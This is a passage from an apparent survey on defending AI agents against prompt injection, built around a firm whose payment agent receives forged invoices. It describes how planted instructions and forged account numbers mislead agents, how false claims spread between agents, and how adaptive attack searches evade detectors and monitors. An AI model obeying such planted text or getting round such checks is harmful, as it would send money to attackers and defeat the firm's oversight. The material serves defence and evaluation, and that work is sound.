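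Hagag and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to oversee the much stronger GPT-5.4, which is a realistic way to save money. But their good result against a compromised agent is also limited, because the attacks used fixed templates and did not adapt to the monitor.

### When a majority vote helps

A firm could also ask several agents whether to make a payment and follow the majority. Suppose five reviewers each give the wrong answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

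$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3 0.8^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.2^4 0.8 + 0.2^5 \approx 0.058.$$

Voting would therefore reduce the error rate from 20% to about 5.8%. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the firm pays for four extra reviews that don't reduce errors.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each reviewer is wrong on 10% of ordinary invoices and 60% of skilful forgeries, and one invoice in five is a skilful forgery. The average error rate is still 20%. Even if the reviewers' errors on any given invoice are independent, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time overall. On the forgeries it is wrong 68% of the time, so voting does worse than a single reviewer on the cases an attacker would choose.

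Agents built on the same model are unlikely to meet the independence assumption. Five copies with the same prompt differ only through random word choice, so an email that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Giving them different instructions may help, but they still share the same training and weaknesses.

Using different models helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Choi and colleagues tested forged mail fields on six models, and they worked on all six. The same forgeries may not have worked on every model, but changing the model doesn't remove the weakness.

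A deployer can test whether two reviewers' errors are independent by giving both the same set of genuine and forged invoices. If each is wrong on 20% of them and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same invoice about 4% of the time. If that figure is 15%, the second reviewer adds little. The test set needs forgeries of the kind an attacker would use, since agreement on easy invoices is a poor predictor of agreement on hard ones.

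Giving reviewers different evidence is often more useful than adding more of them. If all five read only the forged email, they all rely on the same false account number. A reviewer that compares the number with the firm's protected supplier record can catch the change even if it runs on the same model as the others. Its objection alone should stop the payment, because in a majority vote the four reviewers without the record could overrule it. A-MemGuard's consistency check on memories has a similar weakness, since forged records can form the majority.

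### How one false claim spreads

Reviewers also lose their independence when they read each other's answers before voting. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a false claim spreads when agents reuse one another's messages. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if it states the claim or bases its conclusion on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

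Their model gives the probability $s_i(t)$ that agent $i$ relies on the claim after round $t$:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j \in N(i)}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose messages reach agent $i$, $\beta$ is the chance that one such message passes on the claim, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The first term covers agents that keep believing the claim, and the second covers those that adopt it.

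Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of agents connected in four ways.

| Shape of the network | Fitted chance that one message passes on the claim | Final share of agents relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| All messages go through a central agent | 67% | 100% |
| Layers, each passing work to the next | 92% | 92% |
| Layers with extra links between agents in the same layer | 85% | 82% |
| Decentralised, with agents connected directly | 37% | 98% |

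In the decentralised network, the claim reached almost every agent even though each message was much less persuasive. If an agent hears the claim from four others, each with a 37% chance of convincing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.63^4 \approx 84\%$. Agents rarely corrected the error, as the fitted chance of dropping the claim was at most 2.5% per round. Extra links therefore gave agents more chances to adopt the claim without making them much more likely to find the mistake.

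The model also gives a warning sign for early growth. A claim held by few agents tends to spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the network's table of connections, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. Passing this test doesn't make a network safe. In a chain where each agent writes only to the next, $\rho(A)$ is zero, but an error from the first agent can still reach the last. The invoice firm's mail reader, payment agent and reviewer could form just such a chain.

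### Finding the agent or the claim

G-Safeguard represents a group of agents as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and uses a graph neural network to identify agents that appear compromised. It then cuts the links those agents use to send messages, so the rest of the group can continue without them. Using the whole graph can reveal an agent whose messages look acceptable separately but have an unusual effect on its neighbours.

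This approach is less suited to an honest agent that passes on a forged fact. The firm's mail reader may have handled hundreds of invoices correctly, and its job is to report the account number it finds in an email. Cutting its links would also stop the firm from receiving genuine invoices.

Xie and colleagues instead track claims, using a plug-in that handles messages between agents and builds a lineage graph, which records how each claim passes from one message to another. The plug-in intervenes when an error starts to spread and leaves the agents' roles and connections unchanged. In their experiments, it prevented the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

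A lineage graph can show how much evidence supports an account number, though it can't establish by itself that the number is false. Suppose the attacker sends an email with a new account number for the supplier, and the payment agent, the reviewer and the purchasing agent all confirm it. A simple vote counts three confirmations. If the graph traces all three to that email, the firm can see that it has only one source.

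## Server-side measures at model providers, tool servers and registries

With its own software, the firm can trace three confirmations back to one email. It can't retrain the model it rents, change how the payment service handles a request, or inspect a tool before the supplier publishes it. Only the model provider, the tool server and the registry can do those things, and the firm has limited ways to check how well they do them.

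### Training a model to rank instructions

A provider can train its model to favour some sources over others when their instructions conflict. OpenAI's ranking, from highest to lowest priority, is system messages (written by OpenAI), developer messages (the deployer's standing instructions), user messages and tool results. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), expresses the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let $R_0$ be all possible responses, and let $S_i$ be those that would satisfy the $i$-th source in the ranking. Going down the ranking, each source narrows the set to $R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i$. If that would leave no responses, the model ignores the conflicting instruction and $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

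A model should follow an instruction only if it can also obey every higher-ranked instruction. If the deployer forbids payments to new accounts and an email contains an instruction to make one, the model should ignore the email's instruction. Taken literally, however, this rule also allows the model to follow a planted instruction that conflicts with no higher-ranked one, such as a request to copy the payment confirmation to another address. A deployer can guard against this by stating in the developer message that the model must never follow instructions in tool results.

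The rule ranks instructions, so it does not apply to a forged account number. The genuine sender field and the attacker's text also arrive in the same tool message and have the same rank, so the ranking gives no basis for trusting one over the other.

To train GPT-5-Mini, a small model from an earlier generation, to follow the ranking of message sources, the OpenAI researchers gave it easy tasks with a rule from a high-ranking source, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in valid JSON. The tasks had to be easy so that a failure meant the model had obeyed the wrong source rather than lacked the skill. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tried each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the result to revise it, within a fixed number of tries. A short Python program then graded GPT-5-Mini's answers, and the training rewarded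 those that followed the rule. Some tasks also penalised needless refusals, such as refusing to reveal a password labelled as not confidential.

Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model's answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12% of those attacks still worked. Robustness did not improve for conflicts between system and developer messages, and the model's win rate in a comparison of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%.

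*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the first published training on an instruction hierarchy, in 2024, used GPT-3.5 and three levels. The 2026 paper uses five levels and treats violations near the top of the hierarchy as more serious. It found a trade-off between general and specialised performance, so more levels are not necessarily better.

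A model's ranking of instructions is a learned tendency, however many levels the hierarchy has. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give a lower-ranked request too much weight and let it override the system message. This fits the earlier finding that models infer the source of a text more from its style than from its label.

### Classifiers around the model

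A provider can also run separate classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. These are quicker to change than the model, and every customer gets the new version at once. Anthropic added a new classifier to Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to do what its provider forbids) prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". This is a good result, but it covers only one known technique and is weak evidence that the classifier would block new ones.

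Many of these classifiers look for misuse by the customer, which is a different problem from instructions planted in an invoice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If those safeguards also stopped planted instructions, Fable should resist them clearly better than Mythos, but it doesn't seem to. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers had succeeded after 15 attempts in 2.8% of cases against Fable 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 2.0%.

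Safeguards against injection help, though the clearest figures are for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports them from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document a provider publishes about a model's tests. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

A cautious classifier also flags legitimate requests. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a broad range of biology questions sends Fable 5 users to the older Opus 4.8. This matters for agents because Opus 4.8 had a 5.5% attack rate on the Gray Swan test, about twice Fable 5's. A laboratory's invoice for reagents could conceivably trigger the switch, and Opus 4.8 would then handle the payment even if the firm had tested only Fable 5.

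Customers may not know that a safeguard exists. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 on interventions that made the model less effective at helping to build frontier language models. Anthropic did not plan to tell users when this happened. A customer then can't easily tell a deliberately worse answer from an ordinary mistake.

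### Monitoring accounts over time

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attacker who tries 200 variants of the same attack. Account-level monitoring compares requests over days or weeks, and the provider can then warn, restrict or close an account. Providers can also vet customers before granting access, as Anthropic does for Mythos.

Monitoring by a model provider works best when the attacker is one of its customers. Someone who attacks agents by emailing forged invoices needs no account with the provider, and the attempts arrive through the victims' accounts. The provider is still the only party that might notice the same planted sentence in prompts from fifty firms, but to do so it has to compare text from different customers.

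The comparison requires stored data. Mowshowitz reports that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5. If the invoice firm sent a prompt containing a supplier's bank details, the provider would keep those details for a month unless a local layer had replaced them first. A firm that worries about a curious provider therefore gives up some privacy to get the provider's monitoring.

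### Credentials and permissions at the tool server

The payment server can refuse a request whether the model, the runtime or the email led the agent to propose it. The server must first authenticate the caller, usually by checking a token from the firm's login system. It must then authorise the request, which means deciding whether this caller may take this action.

Narrow credentials limit what a stolen or misused token can do. The firm could give its assistant a token that can pay existing payees up to a set amount but can't add new ones, which would require the bookkeeper's own login. The payment server would then reject the forged account. A Progent rule on the firm's computer has the same effect, but an attacker who takes over the runtime can switch off that rule, though not the server's check. Narrow tokens only work if the service offers them, and they don't protect the firm if the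 bookkeeper adds the forged account by hand.

Per-user authorisation addresses the problem that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's (Arceo and Narsing, 2026, *Securing the Agent*). If an agent's token can open every document in the firm, anyone who can ask the agent a question can indirectly read all of them.

Search tools make this worse because they rank documents by relevance, not by who may read them. Arceo and Narsing require each result to pass a second condition. For a query $q$ from user $u$, the server may return only

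$$\{d \in D : \mathrm{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \land\ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\},$$

where $D$ is the shared collection, $\theta$ is a relevance threshold and $P$ is the access policy. The policy compares attributes of the user, such as role and team, with those attached to the document when it entered the collection.

The test used 300 artificial documents belonging to three departments and 300 queries from people asking for another department's material. Without the policy check, 98% to 100% of those queries returned something forbidden, compared with none when the check was on. The check also stopped another 90 queries that contained prompt injections, because the database never gave the model the forbidden text. These results are convincing for the mechanism, but the test used a stand-in for the login system, and the guarantee depends on that system identifying people correctly and on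 every document having the right owner.

If the database first picks the most relevant documents and then removes the forbidden ones, other departments' documents can fill the whole shortlist. In one test, the share of the right results that survived fell from 100% with 100 pieces of text to 0.2% with 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the search was useless at the larger size. Applying the access filter during the search avoids this problem.

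Logs at the tool server help after something has gone wrong. A useful entry records the user, the agent, the exact arguments and the decision. If the agent used one shared token for all its users, a payment server's log shows only that "the assistant" paid, not whose request led to the payment.

### Running the whole tool loop on a server

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, move the agent's loop to a server the organisation controls. In OGX, the open-source system they describe, the employee's computer sends a request to the server, which calls the model, runs the tools, stores the conversation and applies the access policy before returning an answer. This is a local measure for the firm, but the employee has to trust it as a remote service.

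The argument for running the agent loop on a central server is that an employee's computer can then no longer skip the policy check. In the tests, the check stopped all leaks wherever the loop ran. But if the loop runs on an employee's computer, a compromised program there may call a search route that has no check. A firm could get part of the benefit of a central loop more cheaply by making sure that no unchecked route exists. Beyond that, the central loop adds control over the order of tool calls, separate conversation histories for each user, and one log of everything.

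The policy check added about 19 milliseconds per search. Moving the loop slowed the system much more. With the check on, the median time for an answer rose from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds, and throughput with 25 simultaneous requests fell from 4.2 to 2.6 requests per second. The tests waited for the complete answer, so an employee who saw the text appear gradually would notice less of the delay.

Central control also concentrates the risk, because a compromised server or a dishonest administrator could reach every department's data. OGX's threat model excludes both. If a tool has to run on the employee's own machine, the server can't control what happens there. Arceo and Narsing consider the design unnecessary for an organisation with a single group of users who are all allowed to see the same data, which probably describes a small invoice firm.

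### Scanning, signing and pinning at the registry

A registry or marketplace can scan a tool's code before listing it. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). They used CodeQL and Joern, which graphs how data and control move through code, and ran Cisco's MCP scanner on some of the servers. They then matched the findings to public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack patterns to estimate the risk.

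The 86.0% figure refers to suspected weaknesses, not successful attacks. In the OpenClaw audit, a reviewer found that most of the scanner alerts they checked were false alarms. Kumar and colleagues added a language-model check, which may have removed some false alarms, but their figure is better read as a sign of poor coding habits than as a count of servers an attacker can break into.

Scanning is even less effective against a malicious supplier. A payment tool is meant to make transfers, so code that adds an unauthorised one looks much like the tool's normal code. A scan of published code also can't show what a remote server runs.

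Signing detects tampering with a tool between the supplier and the user. The supplier computes a fingerprint of the tool's name, description, input format and code, and signs it with a private key. The runtime recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If anyone has changed even one character on the way, the check fails. The signature has to cover the code as well as the description, or an attacker could replace the code and the check would still pass.

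Version pinning extends the earlier fingerprint check from a tool's description to the whole tool. The runtime runs only the version the firm approved until somebody approves an update. If the tool is on a remote server, the firm can pin only its description.

None of this helps when the signer is compromised, because a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this tool. An attacker who steals the key, or takes over the system that builds and signs releases, can sign a harmful update, and every runtime will accept the signature. The attacker in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, who controls a tool's release channel, can do the same.

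Pinning gives some protection here because the firm stays on the old version while others discover the problem. But it also keeps the old version's faults, and a firm that has already approved the harmful version stays on that one. The registry could require a second signature from a reviewer, so that one stolen key isn't enough. This adds little if the reviewer wouldn't recognise the harmful code and signs whatever the scanner passes.

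### What a customer can check

For most server-side measures, the customer can test behaviour but can't inspect the software that produces it.

| Measure | What the customer has to trust | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | That the provider trained the model as described and still serves that model | How it responds to test attacks, including the public IH-Challenge tasks |
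| Provider classifiers | That they catch attacks and don't secretly weaken answers | Visible refusals; hidden changes only by careful comparison |
| Account monitoring | That the provider uses stored text only as stated and deletes it on time | Almost nothing beyond published policies |
| Tool-server authorisation | That the server applies the rule on every route | Whether one test user's token opens another's data |
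| Tool-server logs | That the operator hasn't left out or altered entries | Whether the entries match the firm's own record of calls |
| Central tool loop | The server and its administrators | Open-source code, but not what another operator actually runs |
| Registry scanning | That the scanner finds what matters and the scanned code is the code in use | The scan itself, by repeating it on open-source code |
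| Signatures | The signer's honesty and care with the key | Whether the signature is valid |
| Version pinning | Whoever approved the pinned version | The fingerprint of a downloaded tool, but not a remote server's code |

Test results can also go out of date quickly, because an operator can change a remote service after the customer has tested it. Confidential computing is meant to let the customer verify which software a remote computer is running.

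### How hardware proves what code it runs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. In the cloud it usually takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the company that owns the computer can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for proof of what is inside, a process called remote attestation:

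1. As the environment starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the first software it loads. Trusted software then records the fingerprint of each further component as it loads.
2. The customer sends a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor returns a signed report with the fingerprint, the random number, and a value that identifies an encryption key created inside the environment.
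4. The customer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those of the expected software, and uses the key to set up an encrypted connection.

The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The key stops the operator from showing a genuine report and then sending the customer's data to a different machine.

Attestation replaces trust in the cloud operator with trust in the chip maker and in whoever examined the software. A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If nobody outside the supplier has read the code, the customer can confirm which program is running but has to trust the supplier about its safety.

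### Omega's protection for cloud agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which applies this to whole agents. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Because the model runs on a graphics processor, Omega connects the virtual machine to one that also protects its own memory. Separate software inside the virtual machine checks each message to a tool or another agent against a policy.

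| Threat | Omega's protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator reads prompts or bank details | Protected memory in both processors | Physical attacks and side channels |
| Someone swaps the model or the agent's code | Their fingerprints go into the report | Faults in the genuine model or code |
| One agent reads another's data | Separate compartments at a low hardware privilege level | Faults in the software that manages the compartments |
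| A planted instruction causes a harmful call | A policy check the agent can't alter | Harmful calls the policy allows |
| The operator rewrites the log | Encrypted entries with a counter that exposes deletions and old copies | False data that the system logged correctly |

A side channel leaks information indirectly, such as through the time a computation takes or its pattern of memory use. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component keeps behaving as it did when they validated it, and don't defend against its later compromise. Attestation therefore has the same weakness as a signature, because Omega can prove that it is running exactly the supplier's release even if an attacker has corrupted that release.

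A full check takes about 26 seconds: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent, and 0.2 for the request and answer. Omega reuses earlier results for the parts that haven't changed, so a later request can need only the 0.2-second check of the request and answer. The researchers used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that a customer who accepts the final report got the result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works.

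In tests on web tasks, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a design that gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine, mainly because a new agent starts in about a tenth of a second instead of 18 seconds. On average, it was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. Bodea and colleagues describe this as matching non-confidential deployments, which is fair for virtual machines but not for containers. The timings also exclude computing fingerprints. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model call takes.

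The prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to separate the agents from the software supervising them, and the researchers tested it without trusted boot, the chain of fingerprints that begins at startup. They estimated that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet tested all the protections together.

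Omega's policies stopped all attacks in five scenarios where the attacks had succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without them. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it faced. In the scenario closest to the forged invoice, a planted instruction told the agent to add 1,000 to a money transfer, and Omega asked the user for confirmation. The invoice firm would get reliable proof that the confirmation request had appeared, but the bookkeeper would still have to notice the wrong account number.

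### Splitting the model to hide the prompt and the reply

Omega loads the model inside the protected environment, but a provider may want to keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it valuable, on its own ordinary graphics processors. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that divides the work to allow this. A confidential virtual machine under the customer's control holds the text and chooses each output token. The provider's processors do only the large multiplications that need the weights.

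The provider must not learn the values it multiplies. Suppose the protected machine needs $EW$, where $E$ represents the customer's text and $W$ is a matrix of weights. It adds a random mask $M$ and sends $E + M$. The provider returns

$$(E + M)W = EW + MW,$$

and the protected machine subtracts $MW$. To know $MW$ without having the weights, it builds each mask from a fixed base that the provider also knows, $M = M_{\text{pvt}} M_{\text{pub}}$. The provider multiplies the base by the weights once, in advance, and the protected machine combines the result with its secret $M_{\text{pvt}}$, which is new for each token.

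In tests with existing attacks, Talaria cut the share of prompt tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%, without changing the model's output. Unlike the split inference in the previous section, Talaria also hides the reply, including any account number in a payment call.

The mask has a gap, however. To protect the weights, the base must have fewer rows than each token's representation has numbers, so it can't mask every direction. If the representation had three numbers and the base covered only the first two, the third would reach the provider unmasked. In general, the provider can find a matrix $V$ for which $M_{\text{pub}}V = 0$, and then

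$$(E + M)V = EV.$$

This gives the provider part of the customer's representation without a mask. The size of that part depends on how far the base falls short of full size. The tests used attacks from earlier work that were not designed for this mask, so 1.34% may be too optimistic for a provider that exploits the gap. Huang and colleagues also assume that the provider follows the protocol, and they exclude side channels.

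In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the company Prem AI, regard trusted hardware as the option that can keep prompts private at large scale today. They expect cryptographic methods to reduce the need to trust the hardware, though these methods need more computing power. Yaluhin (2026), however, found in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that none of the five families of methods reviewed does well on performance, usefulness and fit to realistic threats at once, and that every trusted-hardware scheme reviewed ignores side channels. Yaluhin also found no design that keeps a system with document search confidential from the question to the answer.

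## How well the defences hold up in tests and in use

Attestation can prove which defence a server is running, but measuring how many forged invoices that defence stops takes tests. Most test results so far come from the people who built the defence, and these results can look better than they should if the tasks are too simple or the attacks too weak.

### How the benchmarks work

Many of the figures for Progent, FIDES and CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. In each test, the agent receives a request, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and works through it in an ordinary loop, using tools that change simulated accounts and mailboxes. Each attack case pairs one request with one attacker goal and hides the attacker's text in something the agent will read. At the end, code checks the simulated environment to determine whether the agent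 fulfilled the user's request, the attacker's goal or both.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo gives defences two shortcuts. In all but six of its 97 tasks, the agent can plan every step from the request alone, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. The outside text also rarely contains an instruction the agent ought to follow, so ignoring every instruction in that text works well too. Some attacks are also in implausible places. One is in the main text of an honest person's own website, where a defence can't reasonably tell that the owner didn't write it.

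The AgentDyn benchmark keeps AgentDojo's framework but changes the tasks. A shop may email a one-time code before it accepts an order, and a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first. The agent has to follow these instructions even though they come from outsiders. On web pages, the attacker's text appears in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy in real life.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
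|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| Tasks the agent can't fully plan in advance | 6 | 60 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average tools available | 20 | 33 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn's weakness is its attacks. By default, they use the same fixed wording as AgentDojo's, and Li and colleagues think many newer models were trained on that wording. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 37.80% of the time on GPT-4o but only 0.87% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.37% on GPT-5-mini. AgentDyn is therefore a poor test of security on recent models, but a much better test of whether a defence lets the agent do its work.

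Wang and colleagues classified 41 defences against prompt injection in a survey and also built AgentPI, which has five kinds of task. In each, the agent's next action depends on something it reads, and a matching attack exploits that dependence.

| What the agent has to do | What the attack does | A similar case in the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Call the tool the user named | Switches to another tool | A balance check becomes a payment |
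| Copy a value from what it read | Changes the value | The attacker's account number replaces the supplier's |
| Act on a condition | Fakes the condition | A false delivery note triggers payment |
| Work something out from the data | Corrupts the reasoning | The agent picks the dearest of three quotes as the cheapest |
| Follow a document the user named | Adds a harmful instruction | An extra payment appears on the month's to-do list |

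The second row covers the forged invoice. The other two benchmarks rely mainly on planted commands, so a good score on them shows little about how a defence handles a false account number. But Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already dated, and they tailored their attacks to the tasks rather than to each defence.

### Defences that score well by refusing

In tests on AgentPI, the defences Progent and MELON (which checks whether an action serves the user's task) almost eliminated tool switching and the abuse of delegated authority. Neither helped much against changed values, faked conditions or corrupted reasoning. Both check whether a call is allowed, so a payment to the wrong account can still get through.

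Wang and colleagues compared the defences on utility, delay and trust, by which they mean security together with decisions that a person can understand. No defence did well on all three. Four that only change the prompt, for example by adding warnings or repeating the user's request, took 94% to 105% of the undefended agent's time and left its utility about the same, but gave little protection. Task Shield, which uses another model to compare each action with the user's goal, took 311% of the undefended time, and MELON took 192%.

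Progent needed only 79% of the time because it stopped many tasks early, and it completed fewer than 30% of tasks when there was no attack. Stopping early also explains part of its low attack success rate.

The same thing can happen with any defence that removes text the task needs. Wang and colleagues judged from the designs of 41 defences that 34 can't support tasks in which the user lets the agent act on what it finds. AgentDojo contains few such tasks, so this limitation hardly lowers their scores on it.

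AgentDyn shows the size of the effect. These are its results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
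| DRIFT, which plans first and has a model check departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PromptGuard2 appears to do no harm when there is no attack, but when one arrives it discards the whole tool result, including whatever the agent needed from it. PIGuard often mistakes helpful instructions for attacks. Progent retains far less utility than its designers measured on AgentDojo, where utility was nearly unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger set of tools, which makes accurate permissions harder to write. Errors in the permissions build up over a long task until Progent blocks almost every tool the agent still needs.

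Meta SecAlign, a Llama model that Meta's researchers trained to resist planted instructions, best balanced task completion and resistance to attacks. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. The ordinary Llama model completed 10.0% of the tasks, and 11.9% of attacks succeeded, so the improvement was mostly in task completion.

### CaMeL's zero

CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDyn was zero, but this means little because none of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tried completed any tasks with it. Without a defence, one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 71.7% of the tasks.

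Li and colleagues ran CaMeL from its official code but describe no policies written for the new shopping, GitHub and daily-life tools. Because agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, they also told every agent to finish without asking, so no person could settle a doubtful step.

Ordinary model mistakes are unlikely to explain a zero on both weak and strong models. Li and colleagues blame CaMeL's fixed program, which would make the result almost inevitable because every AgentDyn task needs a step that only becomes apparent later. But unsuitable policies or a faulty connection to the new tools could also produce a zero. Rerunning CaMeL on requests rewritten to mention every step could help identify the cause. *ATrust* also reports a zero, but it used the same tasks, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right.

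The zero is a serious warning for anyone who wants an assistant for open-ended errands. It matters less for the invoice job, because the bookkeeper knows the steps in advance and they fit in CaMeL's five-line program. Even that program could fail if the bank emailed a one-time code, as the bank in AgentDyn does for any transfer above $500, because the program has no line for fetching the code.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

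*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences against an attacker with full access to both the agent's model and its defence. The defences were three detectors, four ways of changing the agent's input, and one model trained to resist attacks. An automated search revised the attacker's text to make the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool. When the defence included a detector, the search also revised the text to make the detector less likely to flag it.

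The adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. On one of the two agents, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time even with no defence. One trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% to 10% of the adapted ones.

This study used 100 test cases and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both now very old. Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial model's weights, and attacks developed on open models may not transfer to it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites results from a large red-teaming competition (an organised attempt to break systems to test them) that showed significant barriers to transferring attacks from open-source models to frontier ones.

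In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The attacks followed one general procedure, which proposes attack texts, scores their results, and keeps and revises the promising texts. Its four versions used the model's gradients (measurements of how small changes in the input affect the output), reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

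The results most relevant to agents are for two prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and repeating the user's request after each tool result. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. The guided search succeeded more than 95% of the time, and people found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against repeating the request. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could complete the user's, so reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help much against it.

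Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, however much computing that took. Some of the 12 defences also address jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and the researchers used different tests for different defences. The 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a forged invoice would succeed in a real office. The study shows that the earlier near-zero rates depended on weak attacks. The researchers also broke Meta SecAlign, which did best on AgentDyn.

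### What happened when others tried in 2026

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether an attack worked. In each of six rounds, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the scores so far to write a new attack. The researchers tested ten defences on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table gives AgentDojo results for four of these defences on GPT-4o-mini.

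| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, another filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, another filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still stopped almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against Progent, the attack succeeded 7.7% of the time. Of the five defences that had best resisted the fixed attack on this model, Progent was the only one AutoDojo failed to weaken. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

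Other models were harder to attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded just 0.3% of the time with no defence, so a low rate with a defence on that model is not evidence that the defence works. Li and colleagues also wrote their own adaptive attacks for AgentDyn, which succeeded 2.1% to 5.6% of the time on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence. Like the earlier studies, the 2026 results show that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, but the attack success rates are far lower. Stronger models explain some of the difference, and weaker attackers probably explain much of it too.

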